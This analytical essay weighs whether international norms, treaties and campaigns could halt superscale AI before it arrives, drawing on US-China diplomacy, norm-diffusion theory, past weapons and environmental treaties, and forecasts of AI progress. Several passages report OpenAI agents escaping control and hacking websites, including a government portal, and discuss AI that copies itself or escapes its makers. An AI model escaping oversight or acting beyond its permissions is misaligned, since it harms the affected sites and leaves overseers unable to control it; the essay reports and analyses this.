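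The campaigners got no treaty, and nothing suggests that they influenced the agenda. Incidents probably did more than the campaigners to bring about the incident channel, since OpenAI's escaped agents had hacked into websites including an Australian government portal. The channel could still lead both governments to think catastrophe more likely, if each learned about the other's narrow escapes. That belief is one of those that can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. But both governments would have to report honestly, which would mean admitting weaknesses to their main rival.

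### How norms cross borders

A norm can spread between countries without their leaders meeting to negotiate it. Scientists who trust one another can pass it on across borders, governments can copy one another's institutions, companies can adopt foreign rules to keep foreign customers, and leaders can follow it because they want other countries' respect.

The scientific network already exists. In March 2024 leading researchers from China and the West, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of computer science's highest prize, the Turing Award, met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. They agreed on several "red lines", including that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. If governments enforced that line, it would block much the same route to superscale AI as Casar's "skinny bill". Two and a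 half years later neither government has adopted it, and Gao's remarks show that some of the scientists closest to the Chinese state oppose slowing down.

Countries have copied milder measures more quickly. Britain founded the first government AI safety institute in November 2023. The United States, Japan and several other countries soon set up their own, and Chinese institutions launched a counterpart in February 2025. A country can run a safety institute at little expense and keep building AI. A government that copied a ban would give up much more, so the spread of institutes is weak evidence that a ban would spread.

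Conditions on market access work by changing what companies do. When the European Union sets a strict standard, companies often apply it everywhere because making two versions of a product costs more than making one. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the "Brussels effect". AI companies can often avoid such standards by staying out of the market. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the European Union because it found the rules there unpredictable. Conditions on market access also don't restrain a company or an army that builds superscale AI for its own use.

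Leaders' wish for international standing can speed up the race to superscale AI or encourage restraint. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues in *Promethean Rivalry* (2025) that prestige became a key driver of the spread of nuclear weapons, as national leaders felt compelled to join an exclusive club. Trump told the APEC leaders that his country was "proud to be the world leader in superintelligence" (Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*). If other leaders admire that, the wish for standing speeds up the race. Xi seeks standing partly through governance. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, he warned against creating "new historical injustices" (Ma, 2026), and he has called for a global framework among developing countries. A Chinese leader who wants to look more responsible than Washington has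 some reason to support a norm against superscale AI, provided other countries share it.

Norms spread poorly between countries when the people who promote them would also profit from them. In his September essay, Amodei called for global pacing, which he said would need China's cooperation, but he also asked the United States to keep its lead and keep restricting chip sales to China. The state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook". The newspaper had its own reasons to say so, but the suspicion is not unreasonable, and people outside China share it. CNAS finds that some developing countries fear that strict safety rules would stop them from making full use of AI, much as countries without nuclear weapons resented those that had them. A campaign led by scientists, or by countries with no leading AI company, might be easier to believe.

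### The Pugwash scientists and Soviet arms policy

The best-known attempt to spread a norm between hostile powers began in 1955, when Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein issued a manifesto warning that nuclear war might end the human race. Two years later, 22 scientists from ten countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and China, met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. The conferences that followed continued through the Cold War. Participants attended as individuals and talked in private, and many advised their governments.

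Missile defence is the clearest case of possible influence. In the 1960s American scientists told their Soviet colleagues that defences against missiles were dangerous, because each side would build more missiles to overwhelm the other's defences. Many Soviet officials found this argument perverse. When Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, made it in June 1967, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, angrily rejected it. Yet in 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which strictly limited such defences.

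In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista gives much of the credit for the treaty to Pugwash and a smaller Soviet-American study group. He argues that Soviet scientists learned the case against missile defence there and took it to their leaders. Sceptics can reply that the Soviet government had good reason to sign regardless of what its scientists thought, because it expected to lose a race to build missile defences. Its system around Moscow worked poorly, and in 1969 the US Senate narrowly approved an American system that might well have been better.

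Both explanations could be true. A weak position may have made the Soviet leaders look for a way out, while the scientists gave them a respectable reason to take this one. Historians find it hard to say how much each contributed because there are few records of the leaders' private reasoning. Soviet participants also needed official permission to attend, and some Western critics saw the conferences as a way to spread Soviet propaganda. That makes it harder to tell whether the scientists were changing Soviet policy or explaining it.

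The dispute extends to the 1980s. In August 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests without waiting for the United States. His adviser Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist with many contacts in the West, helped arrange for American scientists to set up seismic instruments near the main Soviet test site, so that outsiders could check that testing had stopped. Evangelista sees the influence of the transnational network here too, but Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argued in 2000 that economic decline explains most of the Soviet retreat from the Cold War, since the country could no longer afford the competition.

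The United States went on testing despite Gorbachev's restraint, and the Soviet Union resumed its own tests in February 1987. The episode supports both sides of the argument about premise 3. Gorbachev may have stopped testing because of an idea from abroad, but the United States did not follow his example, at least not within 18 months.

Evangelista's explanation of when scientists succeed is also relevant to China. He argues that outsiders struggled to get a hearing in the centralised Soviet system, but that an idea could quickly become policy once the leader accepted it. In the United States, they got a hearing easily but struggled to change policy. If China is similar, its weak public opinion would matter less than the objection assumes, because campaigners would need to persuade only a few officials. The Chinese government has shown that it can restrain its technology companies. In November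 2020 it halted Ant Group's share offering, which would have been the largest in history, two days before trading was due to begin.

The comparison with Pugwash is weaker in other respects. Governments owned every nuclear weapon, so scientists who persuaded a government had persuaded the only possible builder. They also asked for limits on weapons that neither side wanted to use. By contrast, the companies that sell AI earn money from it every day and employ many of its leading scientists.

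### Whether a democracy should race

Max Tegmark, a physicist who is president of the Future of Life Institute, argues that restraint would be in each country's interest even if no other country had set an example. His essay *The Hopium Wars* (2024) attacks the "entente" strategy that Amodei had recently advocated, in which democracies would scale up AI quickly, block their adversaries' access to chips and use their lead to gain military superiority. Tegmark thinks this strategy virtually guarantees that China will race too and that both sides will neglect safety. He calls it a "suicide race" because he expects AGI to arrive before anyone knows how to control it, so both sides would lose as soon as either built it.

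Tegmark proposes that each country adopt binding safety standards for its own protection, as countries already do for medicines and aircraft. Companies could freely develop "tool AI", meaning controllable AI that helps with specific goals, but could not deploy AGI until they had given quantitative guarantees of its safety. The standards would also cover the development of potentially uncontrollable systems. Once the United States and China had each adopted such standards, they would have reason to harmonise them and press other countries to follow. The two governments would not need to trust each other to take the first step, but both would need to believe that AGI is uncontrollable, and Trump has dismissed such warnings as a hoax.

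CNAS reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It accepts that AI's dangers call for cooperation, but rates the potential for cooperation with China on catastrophic risks as only "medium-low", and the potential on military norms as lower still. It considers China's poor safety culture a greater danger than the lack of an agreement. It expects a race to the bottom in standards if the two countries are nearly equal, so it wants the United States to extend its lead as far as possible. It argues that the race is already under way and that there is no better feasible alternative.

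In the model by Roussel and colleagues, racing was hardest to avoid when the two states were evenly matched, which partly supports CNAS. But a country with a lead may not use it for restraint. Amodei now wants to use some of the American lead for safety, while Trump cites the same lead as a reason not to slow down. The Shenzhen understanding went slightly further than CNAS's low rating for military norms would suggest, but it is a weak counterexample because it is an unwritten promise with no monitoring.

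The two sides disagree mainly about which disaster is more likely and which is worse. Suppose racing reduces the chance of permanent domination by an authoritarian state by 20 percentage points and raises the chance of losing control of AI by 10. Racing is then better unless losing control is more than twice as bad as domination. If the figures are reversed, racing is better only if domination is more than twice as bad as losing control. Nobody has reliable estimates of either figure. Tegmark has the stronger case about superscale AI, because a lead helps a country only if it can control what it builds, and CNAS does not explain how the United States would do that. CNAS has the stronger case about ordinary military and economic AI, which a country can control and which its rival will probably keep developing.

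### Open-weight models and foreign chips

Even if a government restrains its own companies, open-weight models can undo some of the effect. Anyone can download such a model's trained parameters and run or modify it, and nobody can recall the copies. Meta's licence for its Llama models forbade military use, but Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted one to process military intelligence. The American company Perplexity likewise removed restrictions from a Chinese open-weight model in early 2025, when it retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions the Chinese government censors.

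The Chinese government encourages its companies to publish open-weight models, and Xi presents China as a pioneer of open-source AI. This limits what American companies can achieve through restraint. If Chinese companies are nine months behind and publish what they build, a model as capable as Anthropic's restricted Mythos might be available to everyone within a year.

Open weights undermine restraint in using AI more than restraint in building it. A downloaded model is only as capable as the one its developer released, and making it far more capable still takes a great deal of compute. If no company trained anything beyond today's frontier, open-weight models would catch up with the frontier and go no further. But they would make it easier to cheat, because a new entrant could start from a strong model and use all its compute to improve it.

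China depends on other countries for compute. The most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese companies can buy under licence is the H200, which Bessent calls second-tier, and he thinks China's own chips are "probably many years behind". Yet the best Chinese models are only months behind, so the chip shortage has so far constrained them much less than the hardware gap suggests. One reason is that Chinese companies have been renting advanced chips in other countries. A rule that took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting is meant to stop this by requiring licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States (Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*).

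The dependence may not last. Bessent says that China has ordered few H200s because it is trying to build its own chip industry. Trump has suggested selling China Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the best. China can also retaliate, as it did in 2025 when it restricted exports of rare earths in response to American tariffs. Its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the new chip rule.

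For the next few years, then, the United States could probably pause without letting China get far ahead, provided that it kept its chip controls. Those controls are hard measures, so this supports the wide reading but not the narrow one. If China stopped first, it would have no comparable hold over American companies, apart from the supply of rare earths, and would have to rely on persuading the US government, which has promised not to slow down.

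## How fast norms and institutions change compared with AI

Premise 4 is that norms and institutions change more slowly than AI does. Their speeds are hard to compare directly because nobody measures norms and AI models in the same units, but dates are easier to compare. The premise counts against social change if governments would lose the ability to stop AI before a norm or law took hold among the companies and states that could build it. A government that has promised not to slow down may change its mind, but perhaps not in time. Trump can veto bills until January 2029, and a treaty could take years to negotiate even if both countries wanted one.

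### The life cycle of a norm

International norms tend to spread slowly at first and then quickly. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) divides the process into three stages. In the first, emergence, campaigners called norm entrepreneurs try to persuade governments that something widely accepted is wrong. Many norms never get past this stage, but if the campaigners persuade enough governments, the norm reaches a tipping point and starts to cascade. Other governments then adopt it, often without pressure at home, because they want to look legitimate, fit in or be well thought of. In the last stage, internalisation, people take the norm for granted and stop arguing about it.

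Their main example is women's suffrage. Campaigners met at Seneca Falls, New York, in 1848, and twenty countries had adopted women's suffrage by 1930. About 48 more did so in the next twenty years, roughly ten times the earlier rate. A projection based on the first eighty years would have been far too low. The small protests of 2026 may be an equally poor guide to how a norm against superscale AI would spread if it reached a tipping point.

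Finnemore and Sikkink think that norms rarely reach a tipping point before a third of all states have adopted them, or about 65 countries today. They also think some states are critical because the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them. For superscale AI, those are the states with actors capable of building it, above all the United States and China. Bans by 65 countries without a leading AI company would not prevent superscale AI, although their disapproval might embarrass those two.

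Norms also spread more easily if they are clear or if they protect innocent people from bodily harm, especially when the causal chain leading to the injury is short. A norm against superscale AI would protect everyone from bodily harm, but the causal chain is long, the injury is hypothetical, and legislators still disagree about what superintelligence is. Campaigners may be able to show a shorter chain. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that norms against smoking suddenly grew stronger once people learned how second-hand smoke harms bystanders.

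### Four campaigns

Earlier campaigns give a rough idea of how long the whole process takes. For treaties, the table lists the year each came into force.

| Campaign | First organised demand | Binding rule | Wide compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abolition of the slave trade | 1787, London abolition committee | 1807, British law (20 years) | About 1867, end of the Atlantic trade (80 years) |
| Tobacco control | 1962, report by Britain's Royal College of Physicians | 2005, World Health Organization treaty (43 years) | Still incomplete after more than 60 years |
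| Landmine ban | 1992, International Campaign to Ban Landmines | 1999, Ottawa treaty (7 years) | About 2003, among members only (11 years) |
| Protection of the ozone layer | 1974, calls to ban CFC gases in spray cans | 1989, Montreal Protocol (15 years) | 1996 in rich countries, 2010 elsewhere (22 and 36 years) |

How fast tobacco control looks depends heavily on which rule one counts and when that rule took effect. Britain banned cigarette advertisements on television in 1965, only three years after the physicians' report, but other rules make the change look slow. Compliance can also lag far behind the law. Roughly a quarter of all the Africans whom slave traders shipped across the Atlantic made the crossing after Britain's 1807 act, and ending the traffic took decades of naval patrols and diplomatic pressure. About one adult in five still used tobacco in 2022, down from one in three in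 2000.

The landmine campaign was quick partly because its supporters went ahead without reluctant governments. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa fourteen months later to sign a ban. This bypassed the United Nations disarmament conference, where any member could block an agreement. About 60 states supported the ban by May 1997, and more than 120 signed it that December. Most armies could manage without landmines, which were cheap and old-fashioned, and campaigners had shocking pictures of what the mines did to civilians.

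The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan all stayed out of the treaty banning landmines. Finnemore and Sikkink point out that the United States felt it had to explain why it still needed mines in Korea, which suggests that it recognised the norm even though it refused to adopt it. A ban on landmines saves lives even if some armies keep theirs, but a ban on superscale AI would be close to useless if it left out the United States and China.

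The ozone treaty did include the great powers. A handful of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, said in 1986 that it could develop substitutes within about five years if regulation made them worth selling. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that did not join and gave poorer countries ten extra years to comply. Like CFCs, AI has few producers, but it is less clear that it has a substitute. Tegmark's "tool AI" is meant to be one, but a company that hopes to automate most human labour may not see it as equivalent.

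Norms can also weaken after governments have adopted them. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice that they would leave the landmine treaty. *Norm internalisation revisited* (2020) argues, against Finnemore and Sikkink's account of the final stage, that norms remain contested even after a cascade. A halt to superscale AI would have to last, and a frightened government might abandon it as these five abandoned the mine ban.

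Suppose we count from the open letter on AI of March 2023. A campaign as fast as the one against landmines would produce a binding rule in 2030. At the pace of the ozone campaign, the rule would come in 2038. It would come in 2043 at the pace of the campaign against the slave trade, and in 2066 at the pace of the one against tobacco. These dates are probably too optimistic for campaigns in general, since all four of these achieved a good deal. The temperance movement shared many organisers with the campaigns against slavery and for women's suffrage, but Finnemore and Sikkink note that it never reached a tipping point. However, they suspect that norms now spread faster than they used to, because international organisations and better communications give campaigners more opportunities. The norm against violence towards women went from emergence to cascade in under twenty years.

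### How fast AI is improving

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, called the model's time horizon. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (20 November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

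Eighteen months is three-quarters of the life of one Congress. At METR's latest pace it is also five doublings, which would take the horizon from 27 hours to

$$27 \times 2^{18/3.6} = 27 \times 2^5 = 864 \text{ hours},$$

or about five months of full-time human work. This shows how much can change while a legislature considers one bill, but it is an illustration and not a forecast. The pace has already changed once. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) the doubling time for 2019 to 2025 was about seven months, and at that rate eighteen months would bring the horizon to only about 160 hours.

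The starting point is uncertain too. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. At the recent pace, horizons would take 13 months to grow from the bottom of that range to the top. Cotra, who works at METR, guessed in January that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours. By March she thought this was far too conservative, but METR's November figure, though measured on different tasks, is close to her original guess.

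Real work is messier than a test, and Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google contradict the extrapolations. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its agents succeeded in October at an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and at 35% of those that would take four to eight. Naam is right about the current level, since these rates are far below what a 27-hour horizon implies. But the agents are improving quickly. In March they had managed only 23% and 13%, so they did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones seven months earlier.

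Models also remain weaker on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff found none of the tests useful. Nobody knows what time horizon would amount to superscale AI. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, doubted that even the full automation of coding need correspond to a finite time horizon.

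### From 2027 to 2050

Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sharply shortened their forecasts in November. Their main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which four researchers spent 11 weeks at the company. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. If AI speeds up AI research, each generation of models could arrive sooner than the last.

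In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to beat top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. Readers cannot check much of the evidence behind this, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found informative, saying it could help competitors. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down.

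Other forecasters expect a much longer wait. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent prediction record, said 2047. Replacing AI researchers is a narrower achievement, so part of the gap between 2027 and 2050 comes from the choice of milestone. The panel also answered in April and May, before METR's study. But the two groups still clearly disagree, because the AI Futures Project thinks AI may be about a year from beating top experts at virtually everything, which is at least as hard as the panel's milestone.

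Whether premise 4 holds depends heavily on who is right about the critical date. If it is 2027 or 2028, none of the four campaigns was fast enough. If it is around 2050, a campaign that moved as fast as those on landmines, ozone or the slave trade would have time to win a binding rule, but one as slow as tobacco control would not. Wide compliance by then would be harder, because on the ozone timetable, counting from 2023, rich countries would comply by 2045 and the rest not until 2059.

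The AI Futures Project's forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, so it doesn't show that a slowdown is impossible. It estimates the time available if norms and institutions don't slow AI development. Institutions can be slow. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and the law came into force in August 2024. OpenAI released ChatGPT in between, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models, which the original proposal had barely covered.

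### The closing window

The British scholar David Collingridge described the difficulty of controlling new technology, now known as the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change its course easily, but they do not know enough about its effects to see why they should. By the time they know, industries and habits have grown up around it, and changing course has become slow and expensive. Collingridge advised keeping decisions easy to reverse instead of trying to predict the effects.

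The first half of the dilemma takes an unusual form with AI. Researchers have warned of catastrophe for years, but governments lack evidence that would convince a sceptic, and the most convincing evidence may come from systems that are already too capable to contain.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) identifies fifteen ways, sorted into four groups, that halting AI development could become impossible before major governments decide to do it. The halt it considers would prohibit large training runs and monitor chips. Barnett belongs to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt, but a government could ask the same question whatever it thinks of AI today.

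- Governments may lose track of hardware, for example because smugglers and legitimate sellers spread chips too widely.
- Limits on training may stop working, because developers learn to train dangerous models with less compute or across many small sites.
- A developer may create a catastrophically dangerous model, or release one.
- Restraint may become politically infeasible, through dependence on AI, the influence of AI companies, or hostility between states.

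Barnett classes five of the fifteen as almost impossible to reverse: continued progress in algorithms, new and much more efficient ways of building AI, the development of a dangerous model, the release of such a model, and the release of AI that can survive and copy itself without human help. Nobody can make researchers forget a better algorithm. A developer also can't prove to a rival state that it has deleted every copy of a model, because the weights of leading open models take up only about a terabyte and training leaves copies on many chips. Running a model may take only a few chips, even if training it took 100,000.

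Progress in algorithms also limits the time available to pass laws restricting AI. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A model that needs 100,000 chips today would need only one of them after ten and a half years at the lower rate, or less than three years at the higher. Neither rate is certain to continue, and a single chip might not have enough memory. But the landmine treaty took seven years and the ozone treaty fifteen, and a law that took as long to pass could be unenforceable by then.

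None of the political pathways is classed as almost irreversible. Barnett thinks governments could reverse the influence of AI companies or a refusal to allow inspections, while dependence on AI and geopolitical change would be difficult to undo. So public opinion can recover from a setback more easily than the technical conditions for a ban can. Campaigners who win the argument late may find that a ban is no longer feasible.

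In the meantime, dependence on AI works against them. As AI enters the economy, the armed forces and daily life, people become more aware of what they would lose by restraining it, even if the danger has grown faster than those losses. Investors put money into data centres on the assumption that models will keep improving. Some people come to rely on AI companions, and others hope for new medicines. Daily users in the Bryson Gillette poll were enthusiastic about unrestricted development, which fits Barnett's expectation, although people who like AI may just use it more. Barnett allows that job losses and misuse could turn opinion the other way.

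People who depend on existing AI could still support a ban on superscale AI. Under the regime Barnett has in mind, they could keep using existing models that are not catastrophically dangerous, so an accountant or a patient would lose nothing they already had. That makes an early ban easier to impose than a late one. Once a catastrophically dangerous model existed, governments would have to monitor how people used AI as well as how companies trained it.

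Barnett concedes that his pathways have no clear points of no return. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or how to tell whether a model could start building dangerous successors by itself. He concludes that governments should act early. But the same uncertainty means he cannot show that it will be too late to act after any particular number of years, which gives reluctant politicians a reason to wait.

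### What a disaster could do

Norms change faster at some times than at others. Finnemore and Sikkink observe that wars and depressions lead people to look for new ideas, and a visible disaster might do the same for AI. American drug law is an encouraging example. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959, and his bill was in trouble. In July 1962 Americans learned that thalidomide, a sedative that one official had kept off their market, had caused severe birth defects abroad. Congress was able to pass a stronger law within three months because a bill and its supporters were ready.

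The ozone hole is a more doubtful case. British scientists announced it in May 1985, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol 28 months later. But Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, maintained that the hole had little influence on the talks because nobody had yet established what caused it. It may have mattered more to the public and to the later decisions that tightened the treaty.

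The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 was a modest warning about AI. The employees' statement, their bosses' endorsements and the Sanders-Casar bill all followed within about ten weeks. OpenAI reports that the work its researchers devoted to safety and alignment grew by 77% between January and September, and that this growth sped up significantly after the company responded to the incident. The reaction was fast by the standards of any of the four campaigns and led to more care, but it did not produce a binding prohibition.

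A disaster would help opponents of superscale AI only if people survived it, blamed AI for it, and still had time to act. Those conditions may not occur together. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, who sees a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or somebody will overthrow the government. Most people who worry about such risks expect them later. But if superintelligence soon followed a disaster on that scale, legislators would have very little time to respond.

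Governments might also draw the wrong lesson from a warning. If an AI system crippled a country's banks, its generals could decide they needed a stronger one for defence. A warning might also fail to stop a race already under way, as in Tan's model. Warnings are therefore most useful where people have already agreed on what to do. Campaigners can prepare for one by drafting laws and winning allies, but they cannot choose when it comes, and nobody should want to rely on it.

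### Buying time

Even a weak norm can help, because if it leads companies to slow down a little, the delay gives the norm time to grow stronger. Suppose developers slowed from doubling the time horizon every 3.6 months to doubling it every seven, the pace of 2019 to 2025. The five doublings in the earlier illustration would then take 35 months instead of 18. Counting from December 2026, AI would reach the 864-hour horizon in November 2029 instead of June 2028, and the United States would have a new president by then.

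This is a strong reply to premise 4, because it makes the speed of AI partly a result of what people decide. It also makes Amodei's hope of gaining a year or two look more valuable than it did as a way to prevent anything. But the gain depends on what slows down. If companies postponed their largest training runs while researchers went on publishing better algorithms and dealers went on selling untracked chips, much of Barnett's window would keep closing during the delay. People would also have longer to become dependent on the AI they already had. Delay is most valuable when it also slows research and chip sales, which would probably take more than persuasion.

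### Whether slow adoption helps

Some researchers think society has far more time to adapt than the AI Futures Project supposes. In *AI as Normal Technology*, which is based on joint work with Sayash Kapoor, Narayanan distinguishes the invention of a method from the development of products that use it and the spread of those products through society. Products can spread only as fast as firms reorganise, workers learn and regulators give approval. On this view, the effects of AI will unfold over decades, as those of electricity did, and norms and institutions can adapt during that time.

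Slow adoption does little to prevent superscale AI from existing, because a company could build it in a laboratory before most firms had learned to use the previous model. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan explain that their argument about slow diffusion concerns jobs and does not cover misuse, because an attacker does not have to wait for an organisation to adopt anything. An AI that escaped its makers' control would not have to wait either.

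Narayanan also claims that developers must test systems such as self-driving cars and booking agents in the real world to learn from their failures, an idea he discusses with Cotra in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* Such testing takes time, and the public may not want to take part. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* identifies this need for real-world testing as a basic difference from the AI 2027 scenario, in which a company develops superintelligence in relative isolation. If true, the claim would help much more, because soft power could then affect development as well as use, with customers, courts and professional bodies slowing developers by refusing to cooperate.

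The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects both slow diffusion and strict speed limits. The evidence from 2026 is mixed, but it favours the AI Futures Project on the speed of AI research, which is what matters here. AI research takes place largely on computers the companies own, and a company can adopt its own models without persuading anyone outside. If METR's estimate for Anthropic is roughly right, this adoption is already speeding up development. OpenAI's figures show that people are still central to the work, and the models' poor judgement about new research may prove a real limit. But that limit would come from the technology, and society could not count on it lasting.

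Slow adoption may even make prevention harder. If AI changed most people's lives only gradually, voters would see few harms that might move them to demand a ban, while AI laboratories continued their work. But people would also come to depend on AI more slowly, which would make a ban less painful. Kapoor and Narayanan, who do not seek a ban, think rivals can match the most advanced models within months, so trying to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading gains little time. They would rather put the effort into protecting hospitals, power grids and laboratories from misuse. That is sensible if the danger comes from people with powerful tools, but it does much less against a system that could outwit the people running the defences.

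## What the history of weapons control shows

According to premise 5, wherever people have stopped a comparable technology, something besides norms was responsible. Weapons are the hardest test for norms because states want them for power, which is also a large part of why states might want superscale AI. A rule's effectiveness depends heavily on what it restrains. A country can promise not to develop a weapon, not to pass it on, or only not to use it. A promise not to use superscale AI would give little protection if the AI could escape its makers' control during training.

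The main treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons differ in what they restrain and in whether anyone checks.

| Treaty | What it restrains | Inspections | Who broke it or stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva Protocol, 1925 | Use of chemical and biological weapons | No | Italy, Egypt, Iraq and Syria broke it; Japan used both kinds of weapon before ratifying it |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Spread of nuclear weapons | Yes, but compulsory only for members without nuclear weapons | Iraq, Libya and North Korea broke it; India, Israel and Pakistan never joined |
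| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Development, production and stockpiling | No | The Soviet Union and South Africa broke it |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Development, production, stockpiling and use | Yes | Syria broke it, and Western governments say Russia has too; Egypt, Israel and North Korea remain outside |

### Scientists against the bomb

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and assigned his patent on it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. After German chemists split the uranium atom in December 1938, he tried to keep nuclear weapons from Nazi Germany by asking physicists in America, Britain and France not to publish anything that would help someone build a bomb. The Americans mostly went along, some reluctantly. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris answered that the idea was reasonable but came too late, because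 the American press already knew of related results. In April 1939 the group published its count of the neutrons that each fission releases. Two days later, two scientists in Hamburg wrote to the German army about nuclear explosives.

One refusal was enough to defeat the earlier attempt at secrecy, as premise 1 implies. Secrecy worked better from 1940, when a committee of American scientists began screening papers for the journals. German researchers wrongly concluded that graphite would not work in a reactor. Szilard had persuaded Enrico Fermi to withhold an American measurement that would have corrected them, though historians disagree about how much the error set them back. In 1942, however, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals no longer carried papers on fission, concluded that the United States was building a bomb, and urged Stalin to build one too.

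Szilard wanted to keep the bomb from Germany, not to prevent it altogether. In August 1939 he helped write Albert Einstein's letter warning President Roosevelt about it, and he later worked on the American project. He reasoned, much as Coxon says Anthropic's staff do, that somebody worse would otherwise build the technology first. By late 1944 it was clear that Germany had no bomb, yet Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left Los Alamos for reasons of conscience.

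Scientists made a more direct attempt to stop a weapon in October 1949, two months after the first Soviet nuclear test. The US Atomic Energy Commission's advisory committee, chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, unanimously opposed a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. Six members thought nobody should ever produce one. The other two, Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the bomb evil and proposed that countries pledge not to develop it, since other countries could probably detect a test without inspectors. Few campaigners against any technology have had as much authority or as good access to a government. In January 1950 President Truman asked his advisers whether the Russians could build the bomb. They said yes, and he ordered the work to go ahead.

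The pledge failed in Washington and nobody put it to Stalin, so its failure does not prove that he would have refused it. But Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later became a dissident, thought Stalin's government would have taken American restraint for a trick or for weakness.

### Why so few countries have nuclear weapons

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Maas counts 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states began or at least considered. Only ten states built their own weapons, so about 70% of these programmes never produced one. One of the ten, South Africa, later dismantled its six bombs.

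Norms contributed to some of these decisions. In Sweden, the women's organisation of the governing Social Democrats came out against a Swedish bomb in 1956 and helped turn the party against it. The government gave up the option when it signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. But the Swedish armed forces also had other uses for the money, and their planners could expect some American help in a war. South Korea and Taiwan gave up their programmes under heavy American pressure, which was hard to resist because they relied on the United States for defence.

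Emery‑Xu and colleagues think the treaty worked because the great powers made it central to their foreign policy, guaranteeing the security of states that complied and threatening those that did not. As those guarantees weaken, they expect countries like Ukraine to want nuclear weapons of their own. They also point out that limiting the spread of a weapon is much easier than limiting the weapon itself. The tenth nuclear state changes the balance of power far less than the first did, so cheating is less tempting and less alarming, and the great powers keep their advantage. An equivalent treaty for AI would let the United States and China keep building while they stopped everyone else. Fewer actors would be able to build superscale AI, but the treaty would not prevent it.

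Norms have been least effective against existing arsenals. The Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges the nuclear powers to negotiate on disarmament, but its review conference ended in May 2026 without a consensus. That October, 150 countries backed a resolution urging the nuclear powers to meet their obligations, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). China and Russia voted against it, and the United States and France abstained. The General Assembly has passed such a resolution every year for 33 years.

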